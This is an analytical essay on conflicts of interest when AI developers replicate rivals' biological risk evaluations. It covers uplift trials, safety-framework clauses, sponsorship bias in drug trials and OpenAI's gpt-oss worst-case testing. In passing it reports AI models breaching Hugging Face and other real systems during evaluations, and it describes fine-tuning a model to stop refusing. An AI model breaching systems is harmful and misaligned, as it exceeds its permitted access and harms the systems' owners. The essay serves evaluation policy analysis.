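# Conflicts of interest when AI developers replicate competitors' biological risk evaluations

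## Biological risk evaluations and what it means to replicate a rival's

A biological risk evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause biological harm, for instance by coaching an untrained person through work that normally requires a specialist. Large AI developers run these tests around the release of a new model, and the results influence how strictly they safeguard it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people trying to make biological or similar weapons.

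The company that builds a model usually also designs, runs and scores the test, and decides how much to publish. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the evaluations of eight developers and concluded that readers could do little more than trust the companies' results. They added that a company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model faces extra safety work, so it has some incentive to test or report too little.

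One answer is to have another team, the replicator, repeat the test and check the original result from the model's developer. Good replicators are scarce because the work requires knowledge of both AI and biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls that combination rare in its report on third-party assessments. AI companies employ some of the people who have it, so a peer company, meaning another AI developer, is an obvious candidate for the job, but an awkward one because it competes with the company whose model it would be checking.

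### Question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies

Most published evaluations are benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed list of questions and a program or a grader marks the answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virology research. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts.

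Anyone who has the questions in a question set can recompute a model's score or test a different model. Ho and Berg point out that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a good score is ambiguous because answering questions about laboratory work falls short of doing it. By mid-2025, models had outperformed human experts on most of the public sets, so reassuringly low scores had become rare.

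In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model freely, looking for dangerous help or gaps in its protections. They produce examples and a professional judgement, which can reveal problems that a fixed list of tests would miss. The Forum warns that the results depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity. Two competent teams can therefore reach different verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake, which makes red-teaming the hardest of these evaluations to replicate strictly.

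An uplift study is a trial that compares people who have an AI model with people who have only other resources, such as the internet. It measures the difference between the two groups, which is closer to what a policymaker wants to know. Most such studies have asked participants for written plans or answers, and the few conducted in a laboratory were small or short. Cost is part of the reason, though staffing may be a bigger one. In a post published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a senior author on the largest laboratory trial said it cost $1.9 million and required four people for more than a year.

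### Elicitation, thresholds and safeguards

Scores on all of these tests depend on how the tester used the model. Elicitation means drawing out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, settings and sometimes extra training. Under-elicitation is testing a model in a way that makes it look less capable than it is. This can happen without bad intent. A tester who gives up after trying a clumsy prompt, or who never connects the model to a search tool, will record a low score and may sincerely believe it. A replicator who gets a lower score than the model's developer must rule out under-elicitation before claiming that the original score was too high.

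Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules meant to stop harmful use. Developers assess them separately from capability. In the order set out in the Forum's report, a developer first assesses whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. If it has, the developer applies those safeguards and then tests whether they work.

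Mixing the two stages would undermine both results. A model that refuses to answer scores badly on a question set, yet anyone who gets round the refusal can still obtain the knowledge. A very capable model may be acceptable to release if its safeguards are strong, so a capability score alone is not enough to decide whether to release it. To repeat a capability test, a replicator generally needs a version of the model with the safeguards reduced or switched off. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, only the developer can grant access to that version. A competitor who tested the public version and got mostly refusals would learn about the safeguards but very little about the capability.

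### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without guidance and with low-risk materials on five tasks that stand in for stages of producing a virus. The team registered its main outcome in advance, and the staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

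That main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. There were only nine successes in total, whereas the team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

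The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, a post-hoc analysis chosen after the results were in. The best estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, or from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%.

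These numbers can be accurately summarized in two ways. One is that AI gave novices no significant help with the full sequence. In support of this summary, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and the result fell well short of expectations. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it.

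The other headline result is that novices with AI got further at almost every stage. The paper reports that they were ahead on 21 of 22 monitored steps. The team's plain-language summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports 16 of 17, alongside the statement that the main result was not significant. Elicitation is also a concern, because participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. METR's post explains that a trial like this measures both what the model can do and what its users manage to get out of it, so it may understate what more practised people could achieve. However, participants who used the models more did not do better on the one task where the team could check.

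The registered outcome deserves more weight than the pooled estimate, since nobody could have picked it to suit the data, but it is too imprecise to be very reassuring by itself. The trial does provide fairly good evidence against a large average effect for novices using mid-2025 models. Without misstating a figure, a company that wants to release a model could lead with the first headline, and a competitor that wants to slow it down could lead with the second.

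The trial's funding shows how hard it is to keep an evaluation independent of interested parties. The funders were the Frontier Model Forum, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belong to the Forum, so some of the money came from a group that includes the companies being tested. During the study, the Forum promised in *Latest from the FMF* that an independent advisory board would review the results and that this review would determine whether and when they were released. Hong and colleagues report that the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on that board, which also authorised publication. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

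The three companies' models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. An outside team could hardly have arranged that without the companies' cooperation. The authors thank staff at all three for help with design and operations, and declare no competing interests. Nothing published suggests that the companies distorted the result, and the team guarded against this well by registering the study in advance, scoring blind and publishing its analysis code. These safeguards proved useful when, after the laboratory sessions ended, the team lowered the pass mark for one task because it had given participants too little material for the original mark to be realistic. It made the change before anyone had matched results to groups. If it had done so afterwards, a sceptical reader could not have told whether the team was correcting a mistake or seeking a better result.

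### Repeating a test, running another, re-analysing the data

A company can check a competitor's result in several ways, and people tend to call all of them replication. In the strict sense, replication means repeating the developer's own test on the developer's own model, with the same questions or tasks, elicitation and scoring. If the results differ, there are few possible causes. According to the Forum's report, these tend to be errors in how the first team carried out its procedure, unexpected sensitivity to small changes in wording, or biases in the scoring.

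Some kinds of tests can be repeated more exactly than others. A question set can be repeated almost exactly, apart from the randomness in a model's answers. An uplift study needs new participants, so the second result will differ somewhat by chance, and when completion rates are as low as Active Site's, one or two lucky participants can change the result considerably. The original model may also have been replaced by a newer one, as four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running.

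A competitor can instead run its own test on the developer's model. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, when each applied its own alignment tests to the other's models. This method can catch problems the original test was not designed to find, but disagreements are harder to interpret because the tests differ. Results can diverge widely even when neither company has made a mistake. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the Active Site trial with another randomized study from the same month, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written biology questions as novices without it. If a developer reported the Active Site result for a model and a competitor reported the written-question result, the competitor would not have refuted the developer.

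The remaining option is to re-analyse the developer's data without running the model again. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, did this for the Active Site trial with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute. They read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In one task, the original coding had 56 people in the AI group choosing the right materials at an early planning step. Only 12 of them, about one in five, succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. The notebooks provided evidence against this. By the new count, only 29 people had used a workable combination of materials and method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%.

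The re-analysts concluded that wrong advice from the models explained part of the poor showing, and found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. The headline percentages did not change, but the trial became less reassuring about newer models. Rerunning the statistics would not have revealed this, because the error lay in how the team had coded events beforehand. A replicator given only a results table cannot find this kind of error.

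The Forum's report sorts outside assessments by purpose, which helps show what each can establish. Confirmation checks whether the developer's own assessment was sound. It includes replication testing and reviews of the method and reasoning, and most re-analysis belongs with those reviews. Robustness means examining the same safety claim with different methods, as when a competitor uses a test of its own. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks. An outsider that does this has joined the original team, so someone else still needs to check its work.

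For replication testing, the Forum asks for a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, but concedes that these are often hard to get. Full repetition is expensive, so assessors more often focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold, which are also the results with the most money at stake.

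### A stake is not a proven bias

A conflict of interest is a stake in the result that could sway a party's judgement, whether or not it does. Anyone can establish a conflict before the test begins by asking what the party stands to gain or lose. Showing bias requires evidence about the party's conduct, such as a scoring rule changed late or elicitation effort that stopped as soon as the convenient answer appeared. Saying that a replicator has a conflict therefore does not accuse it of bias, and a replicator with a clean record can still have a conflict.

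Researchers can also have a non-financial stake in a result. SecureBio built a leading virology question set, and Hong and colleagues had argued that strong scores on such sets may overestimate how much models help people in a laboratory. SecureBio staff then helped produce a re-analysis that weakens this argument. Two of the re-analysis's four authors also appear in the original paper's acknowledgements. These connections are worth knowing, but they don't show that anyone misread a notebook.

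The Forum's report requires replicators to be independent of the development process. A peer company easily meets that requirement because it did not help build the model, but it can still have a large stake in the result. The model's developer also has a conflict of interest, usually a larger one, so a conflict alone cannot be enough to disqualify a replicator. A replicator's suitability depends on how much its judgement can affect the result and whether others can inspect its choices.

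No AI developer is publicly known to have replicated a competitor's biological uplift trial. Even much simpler comparisons have been uncommon. Ho and Berg observed in 2025 that outsiders rarely learned how one company's model performed on another company's test, except on public question sets, where most models already scored near the top. Active Site's trial tested models from three competitors in one laboratory, but a nonprofit ran it, and it yields no separate uplift figure for any of the companies because participants could switch freely between models.

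## What each party gains from each possible finding

A company that repeats a competitor's biological risk evaluation has good reason to run the same test on its own model, since a score is hard to judge without a comparison. The results may therefore show that the competitor's model is more or less dangerous than reported, or that the company's own model is more or less dangerous than it believed. The table shows what the replicating company could gain or lose from each result. Its entries are inferences from the companies' commercial positions, not a record of how any company has behaved.

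| Finding | Sales | Regulation | Liability | Reputation | Release timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor's model is more dangerous | Gains cautious customers; may lose those who want the strongest model | Gains if new duties fall on the competitor; loses if they fall on everyone | Loses if the finding is wrong and the competitor sues | Gains as a careful tester; loses if the report looks like an attack | Gains time if the competitor delays |
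| Competitor's model is safer | Loses a selling point; gains if the model now looks weak | Loses if the competitor can drop costly safeguards | Loses if the model later causes harm | Gains a name for fairness | Loses if the competitor releases sooner |
| Own model is more dangerous | Loses cautious customers; may gain from proof of ability | Loses, as stronger safeguards may become compulsory | Loses, because it now knows of the danger | Loses, with some credit for candour | Loses time while it adds safeguards |
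| Own model is safer | Gains cautious customers; may look less capable | Gains a case for lighter duties | Gains evidence of care, unless the finding is wrong | Gains little if readers discount the result | Gains an earlier release |

Release timing may matter most. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safeguards. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A replication that delayed a competitor's release by six weeks would use up much of such a lead. A bad result on the replicator's own model could set the replicator back just as much. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its coming Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyberattack skill, it kept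 many related research projects on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Safeguards are expensive too, and companies do not all use the same ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Amodei cited very aggressive filtering of biology requests among the decisions showing Anthropic's commitment to safety. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost. A company in that position gains if a replication shows that a competitor's model needs equally strict filters, and loses if it shows that the model is safe with lighter ones.

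A reputation for safety helps with hiring as well as sales. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and adds that candidates may cite such practices partly to please their new employer.

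Legal exposure is harder to estimate. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A fine of that size would matter little to a large developer. A written record of the danger might matter more, because neither company could easily claim later that it did not know.

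The model's developer has roughly the opposite interests to the replicator's. It gains when the replicator confirms a reassuring result, and it may gain even more if the replicator finds that the developer was too cautious and could relax its safeguards. But the two companies' interests overlap where a result would change how customers or governments see AI in general.

### Incentives that run the other way

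A "dangerous" result can advertise the model, because the knowledge that would help an attacker fix a failed experiment would also help a drug company fix one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical abilities among those that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI also expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from science and engineering, including from these abilities. A replicator that shows that a competitor's model is the best at difficult laboratory problems may frighten some buyers and attract others.

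A company that reports danger in its own model does not necessarily lose by it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new weaknesses in many well-defended computer systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. This warning also describes a very capable product. It is unclear how many extra sales such a description brings, and biology may differ from computer security, where the defenders are themselves potential customers.

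A harsh finding about a competitor's model can also hurt the company that publishes it. After OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Free Press Journal describes growing scrutiny of the leading AI companies as a group. These were hacking incidents, but a harsh biological finding would probably also bring scrutiny to the whole group, since a legislator alarmed by one model's score is unlikely to write a law for that model alone.

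Whether more regulation counts as a loss depends on the company. Amodei has called for a law that would have government agencies or licensed outside organisations test frontier models and let regulators block a release. Under such a law, a replication that found danger could keep a competitor's product off the market, but the replicator's next model would face the same tests. A company that already spends heavily on safeguards might welcome this, while one that spends little would have reason to play down danger in any company's models.

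The competitor can retaliate by testing the replicator's models next, so both companies may go easy on each other.

Because of these opposing pressures, a developer has most to gain from finding a fault in a competitor that it does not share, such as careless testing or a poorly protected model. That finding hurts mainly the competitor, whereas evidence that current AI models in general help novices with dangerous work hurts every developer. Readers should therefore check findings of competitor-specific faults most closely.

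### Policy clauses that depend on competitors

Some developers measure risk relative to competitors in their safety policies, so a finding about another company's model can change what they require of themselves. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 developers and found that several do this. They warn that the approach could let standards weaken across the industry over time.

OpenAI's version is the plainest. It announced the current text of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, on 15 April 2025. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more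 protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update focused on this clause.

OpenAI benefits under the clause if it finds that a competitor has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A biological capability test could show only that the model is dangerous, so OpenAI would also need evidence about the safeguards. The last condition limits the benefit, but if "more protective" means more protective than the competitor, the minimum protection required of OpenAI falls whenever the competitor's safeguards turn out to be worse.

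OpenAI also decides whether the clause applies. The announcement gives no outside body a role in confirming that the risks have changed. For ordinary decisions about safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the text may soon change. In its September announcement about Astra, the company still linked to the April 2025 version.

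Anthropic's equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a similar clause until February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but a footnote made that commitment conditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, traces how the condition grew. The original policy of 2023 allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, in which case Anthropic would also press the US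 government to regulate.

The old footnote rewarded much the same finding as OpenAI's clause, but it did not require the competitor to have released anything, so a worrying test of an unreleased model could have counted. The policy also gave Anthropic a reason to prefer mild findings about its own models, because crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic cited this incentive as one of its reasons for the rewrite.

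Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the implied promise to pause. The latest text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its unconditional commitments on biology include maintaining or improving its existing ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make catastrophic weapons. The policy no longer lists a reckless competitor as a reason to lower those protections.

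When deciding whether to proceed, Anthropic may still argue that its own systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems unavoidably pose. It calls this a marginal risk analysis. If it relies partly on this argument and judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its judgement. Evidence that competitors' models are dangerous and loosely guarded makes Anthropic's contribution look smaller, so Anthropic still benefits from that finding under the new policy.

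Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report that contains the analysis. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. This is a stronger internal check than OpenAI describes, but crossing a biological threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to commission an outside review. An outside review is compulsory when a heavily redacted report covers models that have crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

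Williams and Freund argue that keeping the old pledge and then invoking its escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to call the added risk small even when it wasn't. The temptation remains under the new policy, although the company now has to publish its reasoning, with redactions. They also describe an opposing commitment, under which Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. Finding that a competitor is safer could therefore bring Anthropic extra work.

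Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers mainly guard against reviewers who might be too lenient. They bar organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic and reviewers with close personal relationships there, and they warn against teams whose success depends entirely on working with such companies. A general rule against conflicts of interest would presumably also exclude a competitor, but the specific minimum requirements don't cover reviewers who would profit from being too harsh.

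The European Union's Code of Practice gives companies a different incentive, to show that their models are similar in safety to others. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can avoid this by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, with comparable benchmark performance as part of the evidence. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies are also exempt from publishing summaries of safety documents for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

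The provision seems to have been written for companies with several models of their own. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that releases three models at once. If the developer can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller two, it has little more to do for them. If a competitor's model could also serve as the comparison, a company would gain by finding that the competitor's model was safe and its own was no worse, so it would have a reason to be lenient towards both. The company has to make the case, but the EU's AI Office oversees compliance, so the final decision is not the company's, as it is under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies.

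A replicator should disclose any such clause alongside its financial interests, and someone else should decide whether the finding triggers the clause. Otherwise one company could run the test, confirm its own result and relax its safeguards based on that result.

### How far to trust an interested report

Readers can calculate how much to discount a report from a tester with a conflict of interest. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 300 out of every 1,000 models are dangerous, so a reader who knows nothing else should put the chance of danger at 30%.

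If 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a neutral tester that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones will flag 240 dangerous models and 70 safe ones. Of its 310 flags, 240 are correct, so a flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to 77%.

Suppose a tester gains from a flag, so it tries harder to find danger and is quicker to claim it. It flags 90% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. That makes 270 correct flags and 280 false alarms, so a flagged model has only a 49% chance of being dangerous. This tester catches more dangerous models than the neutral one, but a reader learns less from each warning because the tester is only 2.25 times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a safe one, compared with eight times for the neutral tester.

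The interested tester clears 420 safe models and misses 30 dangerous ones, so a model it calls safe has about a 7% chance of being dangerous. For the neutral tester, the chance is about 9%. This is why a finding against interest, such as a company reporting no problem when it would have profited from finding one, deserves extra weight.

The advantage is small here, and it depends on the company having put more work into elicitation, rather than merely setting a low bar for calling a model dangerous. If it caught only 80% of dangerous models, like the neutral tester, while still raising false alarms on 40% of safe ones, a model it called safe would have a 12.5% chance of being dangerous, which is higher than for the neutral tester. To match the neutral tester, it would have to catch about 87% of dangerous models.

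Reducing false alarms would do more to make the interested tester's warnings credible. If it flagged 20% of safe models instead of 40%, the chance that a flagged model was dangerous would rise from 49% to 66%. Readers would only need to know that something, such as a scoring rule fixed in advance, had made it harder for the tester to call a safe model dangerous, whether or not its motives had improved.

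The reasoning fails when the reader is wrong about which finding benefits the tester. Suppose two companies have an understanding, perhaps unspoken, that each will go easy on the other. The tester might then flag only 30% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones.

| Tester | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Chance of danger after a flag | Chance of danger after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
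| Neutral | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Gains from a flag | 90% | 40% | 49% | 7% |
| Gains from leniency | 30% | 2% | 87% | 23% |

A "safe" verdict from the lenient tester barely lowers the chance of danger from the original 30%, even though it comes from a competitor and looks like a finding against interest. The lenient tester's rare warnings should be taken very seriously. A reader who thinks the company is equally likely to be hunting for danger or trading leniency should put the chance of danger after a "safe" verdict at about 18%, more than twice the figure for a company known to be hunting for danger.

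An outsider can also misjudge which finding benefits a company. A company may imply to customers that a competitor's model is weak by calling it harmless, or advertise its own model's strength by admitting that it is dangerous. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei conceded that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the costly decisions he listed. The cost of such a decision can be uncertain too. Anthropic's shares were up 8% when it announced its six-week delay, according to Financial Times figures in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). There is no evidence that the delay caused the rise, but an outsider could not safely have assumed that investors would punish the company for delaying.

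## How interest has shown in companies' tests of rival products

Drug companies have tested their products against competitors' for decades, and the sponsor's preferred result is usually obvious. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined trials of newer antipsychotics, which are drugs for schizophrenia. They took the abstracts of 30 trials funded by a manufacturer of one of the drugs and hid the drugs' names and doses. Two doctors who did not know the sponsors then judged which drug did better. They chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 trials.

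When different companies compared the same two drugs, the winner tended to change with the sponsor. Such reversals are hard to explain by companies paying only for trials of drugs they already believe in, although doing so could let them win most of their trials honestly. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, found a similar pattern for statins, which lower cholesterol. Even among industry-funded trials, results tended to favour the company that had paid.

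Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, took a random half of the trials published in 2011 across all of medicine and analysed the 319 that directly compared treatments in at least 100 people. They called a result favourable if the new treatment beat the standard one on at least one main outcome, or passed the trial's own test for being equivalent or no worse. Results were favourable in 83.3% of company-funded trials, compared with 58.6% of those funded only by governments and other nonprofit bodies. Because more than half of the trials without company money also favoured the new treatment, a favourable result by itself is weak evidence of bias.

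The best estimate of the average effect comes from Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence. The review drew on 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that industry-sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions also matched their own results less often. The 1.27 ratio is hard to compare with the 27 wins out of 30 in Heres and colleagues' study, because they did not rate unsponsored abstracts and some of the 27 winning drugs may really have been better.

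Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the trials funded only by industry and in about 80% of those with mixed funding. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials had a positive main result, compared with 67% of the others. Among trials that used another active treatment as the comparison, the rates were 85% and 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 37 trials in the whole study had no declared industry funding, so it could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

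### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

Heres and colleagues also read the full reports to see how sponsors' drugs so often came out ahead. They found few signs of deliberate deception. Company trials often had better methods than independent ones, including larger samples and more careful data handling. The likely sources of bias were mostly subtle choices that a sponsor could defend individually, and the researchers stressed that they could not prove any of these choices had changed a result.

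Dose was one such choice. Evidence from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. Its manufacturer ran trials at 2 to 6 mg, while competitors consistently used higher doses, some allowing up to 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out the 20 mg dose that Heres and colleagues considered most effective.

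Sponsors could also gain from the choice of patients and comparator. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when companies began testing several newer drugs against it, so some patients would already have tried it without success. Enrolling those patients would put risperidone at a disadvantage, yet few reports stated whether the trial had excluded them. Heres and colleagues also questioned the value of comparing weight gain when the sponsor's drug was already known to cause little and the competitor's a lot.

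The endpoint, the outcome that decides a trial, also left room for companies to favor their own products. Many companies ran noninferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is no worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. In some antipsychotic trials, the margin was so wide that a drug could pass with just over 60% of its competitor's effect. Flacco and colleagues found that 55 of 57 company-funded trials designed to show noninferiority or equivalence succeeded.

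The wording of some reports also favoured the sponsor. They described results in its favour at length and mentioned the others only in a brief sentence at the end. If one method of accounting for patients who dropped out showed no difference between the drugs, authors could give more space to a method that showed one.

Sponsors usually controlled the data as well. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor in only one trial. That control gave sponsors an opportunity to interfere, but it is not evidence that they falsified anything.

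Someone testing an AI model faces similar choices. Elicitation is comparable to dose, because a tester can tune the prompts for one model and use generic prompts for another. Choosing a question set is like choosing an endpoint, and deciding how close two scores must be to count as equal is like setting a noninferiority margin. A check for invented data would not detect bias in these choices. Heres and colleagues suggested that a sponsor ask its competitor what dose to use, or take advice from outside experts and name them in the report. Someone replicating an evaluation could do the same for elicitation settings.

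### When a convenient finding is correct

A later analysis of the same class of drugs shows why a sponsor's stake in a finding is not enough to show that the finding is wrong. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (Leucht et al., 2009) pooled 78 trials with 13,558 participants. Leucht and colleagues chose their main outcome, a standard symptom score, in advance. They left out trials in which everyone knew who was taking which drug, because their earlier work had found that such trials favoured the sponsor. Removing the company-funded trials did not change the results, and a separate statistical test found an effect of sponsorship for only one pair of drugs.

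Olanzapine did better than aripiprazole, quetiapine, risperidone and ziprasidone in this analysis. The comparison with aripiprazole used two trials funded by aripiprazole's manufacturer, which had therefore published a finding against its own interest.

Eli Lilly, which makes olanzapine, had a stake in the same question. In *Maintenance of response with atypical antipsychotics in the treatment of schizophrenia*, Lilly employees and a contracted writer reported that olanzapine was better than quetiapine, risperidone and ziprasidone at keeping patients well once they had responded, but not significantly different from aripiprazole. The two analyses measured different things, so neither replicates the other, but Lilly's conclusion in favor of its own drug pointed in the same direction as the pooled evidence. Rejecting it because of who wrote it would probably have been a mistake.

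Leucht and colleagues suggest that setting outcomes in advance stops authors from presenting only the results they like. That would explain how abstracts could be so one-sided while the underlying numbers were fairly sound. But a moderate bias could still have gone unnoticed, because only 22 of the 78 trials were publicly funded, which made the results without company trials less precise.

For an AI evaluation, the best evidence would likewise be a scoring rule fixed before anyone saw the results and a repetition by someone without the same stake. Where neither exists, a reader can still ask whether a test's known weaknesses bias the result towards the answer its author wanted or away from it.

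### OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI prepared for this by acting as an attacker. It trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biology and web browsing to make it as capable as it could.

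OpenAI compared this worst-case version of gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its o3 model, which it had judged to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk. The comparison used four sets of biology questions. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one set and scored lower on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open models. Its lead over the best open competitor was small or within the margin of error on three sets, but it was significantly better than all three on the fourth, a new set that OpenAI had built itself.

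OpenAI had a clear interest in the comparison. Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to how much danger gpt-oss would add to what was already available, so high scores for competitors' models strengthened the case for release. A clause in OpenAI's safety policy works similarly. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the best open model, and therefore to want competitors' models to score lower.

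The main flaw in the set-up weakened the case for release. OpenAI did not give competitors' models the same extra training or tools as gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do at worst. Equal treatment would probably have narrowed the gap and made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition to the danger. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not rig the comparison to get its release approved.

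The wording is easier to criticize. Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may "marginally increase biological capabilities" without substantially advancing the frontier, but they set no numerical threshold for a substantial advance. A competitor could have summarized the same scores by saying that OpenAI was about to release the most capable open model for biology.

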